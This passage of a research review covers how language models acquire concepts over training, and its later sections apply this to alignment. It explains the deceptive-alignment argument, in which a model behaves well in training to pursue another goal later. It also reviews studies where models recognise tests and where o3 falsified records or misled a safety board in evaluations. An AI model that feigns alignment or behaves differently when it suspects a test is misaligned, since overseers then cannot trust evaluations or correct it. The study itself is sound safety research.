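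They used the same kind of weight statistics as van der Wal and colleagues to divide training into phases. In the smallest model, all four orders produced the same sequence of phases and differed only in how long each phase lasted. This description is coarse because it uses only five states, all based on weights. Two models could pass through the same phases and still learn, for example, questions and relative clauses in opposite orders.

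The effects on grammar were mixed. Sorting by verb variety improved scores on one test of questions by about nine percentage points on average, though not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by frequency lowered scores on phrases like "at most" by about 14 points, and sorting by age of acquisition had no consistent effect. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage, so the direction of sorting matters for small models. Most differences were smaller in larger models.

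The age-of-acquisition order did not match a child's experience, because the samples with low scores on the three measures, which came first, tended to contain computer code, structured data and specialised vocabulary. Sorting also changed which sources the model was trained on at each stage. In the frequency order, for example, programming sites came early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore don't attribute the effects to linguistic difficulty alone.

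Curricula look more useful when training is short. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that some combinations of difficulty measure and schedule beat random order, mostly in the early and middle parts of training, and that a curriculum can serve as a warm-up before random training. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' result for short training times. A good order may only help a model reach the same end result sooner.

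#### Curricula in BabyLM

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curriculum learning was again the most popular approach among entrants, but that the most effective entries changed the network's design, training objective or training procedure. This is only indirect evidence against curricula, since a curriculum may still have helped a weak entry a little.

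*Language Exposure Matters* (Hwang, Edman and Fraser, 2026), a multilingual study from the 2026 round, isolates the effect of order better. It trained models on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese. Some models trained on all three languages mixed throughout. Others trained on the same text, but started with only the dominant language, and the other two were added later. Mixed training did better in all 15 comparisons. When English made up 80% of the text, the staged model scored about 6 points lower on Dutch and 4 points lower on Chinese than the mixed one. Each setting had only one run, but chance is unlikely to have produced the same result 15 times.

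Staging hurt here because the model didn't see two of the languages for a large part of training. Milder curricula can help. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a successful entry that trained first on sequences of at most 32 tokens, then 64, then 128, and then on the full text, which loosely resembles Elman's growing memory. It averaged 60.99 on tests of language understanding, slightly above the 59.70 of a similar model trained without the curriculum.

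#### Video in the order of infancy

The clearest benefit of a child-like order may be in vision. In 2023 Saber Sheybani and colleagues trained networks on video from infants' head cameras and varied which age group came first. Networks that started with the youngest infants' footage did best on later tests. The researchers attributed this to the footage being slower and simpler, because young infants do not yet move around. An infant's early experience might therefore be a useful curriculum for vision, even though the evidence for language is mixed. However, the experiment measured the networks' final performance, so it does not show that they acquired categories in the order that infants do.

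### What "universal" can mean

Most of the language models in these comparisons learned by predicting the next token, and nearly all of them learned from large collections of English text, mostly from the web. Because they learned from similar text, their results are not independent evidence, and any agreement between them may reflect the text as much as how networks learn.

Some evidence comes from outside this group. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the phases they found resemble those in models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides, and in older recurrent networks. So the coarse sequence stays similar when the objective changes moderately or the design changes a lot. But Wu and colleagues found weaker agreement between convolutional and fully connected networks, even on identical pictures, and the experiments with Muon suggest that a different optimiser can change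 which features a network uses first.

Language models trained in the usual way on broad English text seem to learn easy, common skills before hard, rare ones, in roughly the same order from model to model. The order is much less certain for skills of similar difficulty, and it may not hold at all for a model trained on very different text. Researchers could test this by training models on two texts made from the same material, one in which translation is common and arithmetic rare, and one in which the frequencies are reversed. If the models learned the two skills in opposite orders, that would show that the shared order comes from the data.

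Agreement among language models also adds little to the case that children learn in the same order. Children don't learn from web text, and predicting the next word is at most part of what they do. Liu and colleagues cite work by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, who found that language models learn mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, although nobody sorted the training data that way. This match is more interesting than agreement between two similar models, because language models and schoolchildren have very different kinds of experience. But schools teach easy skills first and prerequisites before the skills that need them, which may be enough to explain the match.

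## Whether learning order can forecast alignment-relevant concepts

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some concepts are directly relevant to it, including deception, human intentions and being tested. A model must have the concept of a test before it can behave well only when it suspects it is being tested, so developers have good reason to want to know when models will learn that concept. The order in which a model learns such concepts could also matter, because it may affect what the model ends up valuing.

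### Why the order could matter

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. Such a model would behave exactly like an aligned one during training, so he asks which kind of model gradient descent is more likely to produce.

He assumes that a model starts with proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the goal its developers intend. His example is a game-playing agent that should collect a coin. If the coin is always at the right end of the level, "go right" works as well as "get the coin". Training on more varied levels exposes the difference and gradually corrects the proxy. If the proxy is fully corrected before the model understands that it is in training, the model already pursues the right goal by then. Deception would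 not improve its score, so gradient descent does not push it toward deception.

Suppose instead that the model understands its training while its proxies are still faulty. Its behaviour then doesn't reflect everything it knows about what its developers want, and using that knowledge would raise its score. Gradient descent could either tie the model's goal to that knowledge or leave the faulty goal in place and make it long-term. A model whose goal is to collect coins indefinitely, and which knows that training could change that goal, has a reason to behave as its developers want for now. Hubinger thinks the second change is easier because it is small and immediately lets the model use everything it knows about its developers' wishes. After that change, the score no longer depends on which goal the model has, so training stops correcting the goal.

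Hubinger expects a model to understand its training process before its proxy goals perfectly match the training objective. This is because each further correction to a proxy that mostly works brings a smaller gain, and on hard tasks most of the early improvement comes from learning about the world. He makes an exception for very simple goals, such as predicting text, which a model might learn perfectly early on.

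David Wheaton is much more optimistic in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. He expects developers to keep pretraining models on large amounts of data and then to train them to follow directions within ethical limits. Pretraining would expose such a model to a great deal of text about instructions, promises and harm before anyone trained it to pursue a goal. Fine-tuning might then quickly connect its behaviour to those concepts, before it had a long-term goal of its own to protect.

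But as Hubinger points out, language models also learn many facts about training by predicting papers about it. He thought that the models of the time lacked situational awareness, meaning the knowledge that those facts apply to themselves. The disagreement is therefore about whether training fixes a model's goals before the model develops situational awareness. If a model could recognise kindness before it could recognise a test, that would support Wheaton's side a little, but it would not show that kindness guides what the model does.

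The order also matters less if training produces much the same model whichever route it takes. Hubinger gives evidence on both sides and leans slightly towards this view. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on identical data, sometimes generalised very differently to new tasks, but networks learning arithmetic can settle on the same exact method after a long period of little apparent progress. He argues that deception still has an advantage if the route is unimportant, because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, whereas a sincere model needs the right one. However, both models have to represent the developers' goal to score well. A sincere model might need only a short link to that representation, which would make it about as simple as the deceptive one.

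### Prerequisites as a lower bound

The simplest way to forecast when a model will learn a concept is to list what it must learn first. For example, if understanding false beliefs requires keeping track of where things are, a model won't understand false beliefs until it can do that. This method gives the earliest point at which the model could learn the concept, but not how much later it will.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested this example in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. In one of their 192 passages, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge, and David comes back to fetch it. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "garage" and "fridge" at checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. They also asked about plain facts, such as where the wine ended up and who had moved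 it.

In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on the facts generally rose earlier and ended higher than accuracy on beliefs, as expected. But the model never learned to identify reliably who had put the wine in the garage, although it often correctly answered where that person would think it was. To a human reader, the belief depends on that fact, but a forecaster who waited for the model to learn the fact would have missed when it began to pass the belief test.

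An intuitive prerequisite may therefore not be one for the model, and checking would mean training another model on text that lacks it.

### Predicting a curve from other tasks

Liu and colleagues tried to predict a task's whole learning curve without testing the model on that task during training. For each task, they gave the model prompts with worked examples, such as verbs with their "-ing" forms, and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. The average over many prompts is the task's function vector, a pattern of activity that stands for the task. The similarity between tasks with vectors vᵢ and vⱼ is

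K = exp(−|vᵢ − vⱼ|² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The predicted accuracy on a new task at step t is then a weighted sum of the accuracies on the other tasks at the same step:

â(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + ...

The weights come from the similarities and stay fixed throughout training. Across 26 composite tasks and nine models, the predicted curves followed the real ones fairly well. The average R², here the squared correlation between the two curves, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. The average error was between 0.07 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy.

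Liu and colleagues' formula fills in a task's missing accuracy curve from curves that researchers already have, so it is not yet a forecast. It needs the other tasks' accuracies at step t, so researchers can't use it to predict accuracy at step 100,000 until the model has reached that step. Liu and colleagues also build each task's vector only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so a task has no vector until some model can do it. They leave out tasks whose accuracy hardly changes, which removes most of the skills that never appear.

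The squared correlation also does not capture some errors that matter for predicting when a model acquires a concept. A prediction that is half the true accuracy at every step correlates perfectly with it, but if the true accuracy climbs to 90%, the prediction stops at 45% and never crosses a 50% threshold. Something like this happened when Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to predict the composites. Averaged over the nine models, R² fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, but the error rose from 0.105 to 0.24. Researchers forecasting a new alignment-relevant concept would often be in this position, with measurements of its simple parts but not of any similar composite.

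A real forecast could apply the weights from an older, finished model to a newer one still in training. This would predict learning in advance only if the newer model reliably learned similar tasks first. Liu and colleagues suggest a more modest use: checking whether a new model is acquiring skills earlier or later than expected.

### Matching features across checkpoints

A crosscoder can trace a concept inside a model without a test designed for that concept. It describes the network's activity at every checkpoint as a sum of a few features from one large, shared dictionary. Each feature is active on the same pieces of text throughout, but it has a separate vector for each checkpoint. The length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present, so plotting the length against training steps shows how the feature develops.

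Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features that were not there from the start began to form around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. Features that respond to the previous word appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that find an earlier occurrence of a word and help repeat what followed it appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

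A feature's complexity only weakly predicted when it was strongest. A language model rated 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation. Someone who knew only that *deception* is a complex concept could therefore predict little about its timing, except that it would probably not come at the beginning.

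In the experiment, most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions around step 1,000, and they kept turning slowly afterwards. A probe trained on a very early checkpoint would therefore probably stop working soon after, even if the model still represented the concept.

Ge and colleagues' method analyzes training after it has happened, because the dictionary has to fit all the checkpoints together. *Crosscoding Through Time* depends even more on hindsight, because it selects checkpoints to compare using jumps in task accuracy and changes in the model's internal activity. It then measures how much each feature affects the answers at each checkpoint. This can reveal which features came before a skill in a finished model, and researchers could watch for similar features in the next one. But a concept that rarely appears in ordinary text may not get a feature at all, and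 many alignment-relevant concepts rarely appear there.

### When a concept becomes steerable

To steer a model, researchers add a vector that represents a concept to its internal activity and see whether the output changes. If adding a vector for anger makes the output angrier, the vector influences the model's behaviour as well as describing its activity. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this at checkpoints of the language model Crystal, after briefly training each one on dialogue. Steering towards anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. Before then, the model could already express anger when prompted to. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and to a lesser degree.

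The date when a concept becomes steerable therefore doesn't show when the model acquired it. That date may also depend on the size of the model's internal activity, because She and colleagues used the same steering strength throughout. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that internal activity in a small OLMo 2 model was about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same amount of added noise disturbed the late layers much less. If activity also grows during training, the same steering strength could seem to work at one checkpoint and fail at another for the same reason.

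She and her colleagues steered the model towards correct answers on questions about facts and common sense, which lowered its accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. This did not directly test truthfulness, because a vector that helps a model find the right answer may not control whether the model reports an answer it already has. For emotions, they noticed that the concept's direction changed abruptly near the checkpoint where steering began to work. They regard such signs as rough cues, which a developer could use to detect a change as it happens but not to predict one a month ahead.

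### What models learn about beliefs and morals

Some alignment-relevant concepts appear at a roughly known point in training. In Rivière and colleagues' experiment, only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 performed above chance on false-belief tasks, and only late in pretraining. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance regardless of size.

Even the late success depended on wording. The models passed when the passage ended "David thinks the wine is in the", but did worse than chance when it ended "David goes to get the wine from the". OLMo 2 13B also wrongly favoured the garage after "Marta thinks", although Marta had moved the wine herself. Perhaps it had learned that writers often use "thinks" about people who are wrong, and applied this too widely. Its accuracy on "thinks" passages about well-informed characters fell suddenly late in pretraining. Later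 fine-tuning improved its answers about David when "thinks" was absent, but did not correct the mistake about Marta.

A model may also pass a theory-of-mind test without a concept of belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter model that track a mismatch between a representation and the present state of the world. The same signature appeared for out-of-date photographs, which involve nobody's beliefs, and for a task that was not in natural language. The model may have other machinery specific to beliefs, but passing the test is not enough to show when that machinery developed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older example of the same problem, in which GPT-3.5 could predict that someone would be fooled by a wrongly labelled bag, but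 often made the same prediction when the bag was transparent.

Moral distinctions appear much earlier, at least in a crude form. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. By step 1,000, the probes began to separate sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". A harder set used words that are mild by themselves, so the moral difference came from their combination, as in lying to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. Probes began to separate those sentences at about step 5,000, or some 10 billion tokens, though this ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across repetitions.

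These dates depend heavily on vocabulary. A classifier that ignored word order got 63% of the harder sentences right, and Reblitz-Richardson warns against treating the dates as the order in which moral concepts form. Probes that transferred to a type of sentence they had not been trained on are better evidence of a general distinction. Telling good from bad also falls short of understanding morality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) separates detecting moral content from distinguishing between values such as care and fairness. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models form separate directions for such values during pretraining, and that later training rearranges this structure.

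How early a model learns a concept is also a poor guide to how secure the concept is. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned a model on moral stories, on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary text. Probe accuracy ended at about 75% in all three cases, but small amounts of noise broke the distinction in 10 of the 16 layers after training on the bare statements, compared with 6 or 7 for the other texts.

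### A forecast for "this is a test"

Being tested is the best concept for a worked example, because several groups have measured it at different stages of training. David Demitri Africa describes the underlying ability as inferring a hidden fact about the situation that produced a conversation. He warns that rewarding a model for acting differently in tests might teach it the behaviour without the inference. A plausible list of parts, with the best dates available, looks like this:

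| Part | Approximate date | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what a test is | First tens of billions of tokens | Inferred from when word similarities settle in Pythia and OLMo |
| Tells test prompts from ordinary ones | By the end of pretraining in OLMo 3 | Nobody here tested earlier checkpoints |
| Tracks what someone else knows | Late in pretraining in larger OLMo 2 models | May not be necessary |
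| Applies these ideas to itself | No date | Hard to separate from repeating what people write about AI |

The evidence on when models can tell test prompts from ordinary ones comes from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a real user or an evaluator. They then checked, in six models, how well it separated ordinary chat messages from questions in an honesty test. At the best layer, it correctly ranked a random chat message and test question more than 70% of the time. Choosing the best layer inflates this figure, and the probe may also be picking up differences in topic and style. Still, it could separate the two kinds of prompt in both OLMo 3 models before any fine-tuning, and it did so more clearly afterwards.

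The latest of the three dates gives the forecast that a model will not recognise a test before late pretraining. Its reliability depends partly on how often models learn a composite before at least one of its parts, which happened in 22 of Liu and colleagues' 76 cases. At that rate, a lower bound based on two parts would hold about 71% of the time. Comparing each composite with each of its parts separately, the composite was learned first in 25 of 152 comparisons, or 16%. If that rate applied independently to each of the four parts in the list above, the bound would hold only 49% of the time. These figures are a very rough guide here because they come from tasks like putting "running" into capitals, but they show that adding prerequisites to a list can make the forecast less reliable.

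In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints 444 safety prompts and sampled eight answers to each. They then had another model look for remarks in the written reasoning that this might be a test. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the reasoning passages contained such a remark. This fits the forecast but is weak evidence for it, because early checkpoints often wrote no reasoning to judge, and the internal distinction may have formed much earlier than the remarks.

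The later changes had little to do with prerequisites. Remarks about testing became more common with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They became rarer after preference training, which teaches the model to favour one answer over another. They then increased by about half on average during reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that 21% of the example answers to safety prompts already mentioned a possible test, which likely explains the first increase. A developer could have predicted that increase by searching the fine-tuning data, without any theory of learning order.

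The fall is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from preferred answers that mentioned testing less often, in 8% of cases. A commenter on their post objected that the rejected answers mentioned it even less, in 1.6%, so preference training should have made the remarks more common. Heidari and colleagues, who used different prompts, did not find a fall. They found possible signs of test awareness in 3.4% of the 32B model's answers after supervised fine-tuning and 3.8% after preference training.

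*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) reports a larger change. During reinforcement learning to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested this way rose from 2% to 20.6%. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability. The training included no alignment tests, so o3 was not just learning to label them. Something similar may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* quotes its system card as saying that such remarks increased over training. A forecast based on pretraining alone would have missed both increases.

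### Where such forecasts break down

The point in training at which a model learns a concept is hardest to predict when the concept is rare. If only a few documents in a billion describe an AI system working out that it is in a test, learning the idea hardly improves next-word prediction, and a small change in the data could make the model learn it much earlier or later. Predictions also depend on when the training data were collected. Pythia's data predate most public writing about tests of language models, so a prediction based on Pythia is likely to be too late for a model trained on the web of 2026.

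*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at recognizing tests, across several model families. Predictions based on small models may therefore also place a concept's appearance too late for large ones, although a regular trend would let researchers correct for some of the difference.

Even correctly predicting when a model learns a concept may not tell us when its behaviour will change. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between how test-like a model's internal representation of a prompt was and whether the model mentioned a test (the correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model). But steering the representation towards the test-like side made models mention tests more often. In OLMo 3 7B, this effect grew with each stage of fine-tuning, while in the 32B version it was strongest in the model straight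 from pretraining. Two models of the same family can therefore differ in the order in which a concept becomes detectable in their representations, appears in their output and can be used to steer them.

OpenAI's results show a similar gap between reasoning and action. In a test where o3 could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight during training, but its overall rate of misaligned actions did not change much. In another test, which tempted it to falsify records, later training cut such reasoning from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. The model had also increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it, which a search for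 "test" would have missed.

None of these measurements shows when a model acquires the concept of deception itself. A test would need to distinguish a model that says something false by mistake from one that represents the truth, represents what its listener will believe, and chooses the false statement because of what the listener will believe. Researchers would have to test all three parts on the same facts at each checkpoint. An early result could also be misleading, because a learner may briefly apply a new distinction to cases where it doesn't belong.

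Most of the dates come from Pythia, OLMo and the LLM360 models because their developers publish checkpoints. The most capable models have no public checkpoints, so outsiders can't check forecasts about them. Their developers could test every checkpoint directly without forecasting, but these tests become less trustworthy once a model learns to recognise them, because it may then behave differently. A rough forecast of when that will happen would help developers decide which earlier checkpoints to examine closely, and when to start relying more on the model's internal activity than on its answers.

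### Whether children's order helps

Children are the only other well-studied example of a learner acquiring ideas about minds, morals and lying. Most start to pass standard false-belief tests at about four. Many tell simple lies before that, such as denying that they peeked at a hidden toy, and later get better at keeping a story consistent. The early denials may not require any idea of what the listener believes, since a child may just have learned that saying "no" tends to avoid trouble.

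This suggests the hypothesis that training might reward a false report of success before a model can reason well about anyone's beliefs. If so, a model's failure on false-belief tests would not be evidence that it won't mislead people. But developers can reach the same conclusion by observing models, and the rewards that shape a model's false reports are more relevant than toddlers' reasons for making false statements.

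Moral development offers a more specific prediction. Jean Piaget reported that younger children judge an act more by the damage it does, and older children more by the intention behind it. Some of Reblitz-Richardson's harder sentences vary a person's motive and others vary the consequences, so researchers could compare when models learn each. They would have to match the wording, because "hurt" sounds worse than "wealthy" whatever the sentence is about. If models still learned consequences first, the agreement with children would be interesting, but two items would fall in that order by chance half the time.

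Children's learning order is useful for forecasting only if it improves on predictions made from earlier models. One could test this by predicting when a new model will acquire a set of concepts from when an older model acquired them, then checking whether adding the ages at which children acquire them makes the prediction more accurate. For most concepts it probably won't, because older models resemble new ones in design, training text and learning method, and their learning orders already agree fairly well when researchers use a fixed accuracy threshold. Children are much less similar to new models. OLMo 2, for example, began to pass false-belief tests only after training on orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

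Children's development could be more useful than earlier models for forecasting a concept that people have but no earlier model has acquired. Researchers would have no date of acquisition from an older model, but studies of children might suggest what tends to come first. Researchers would still have to check that a network also needs each suggested prerequisite, as the story of David's wine shows.
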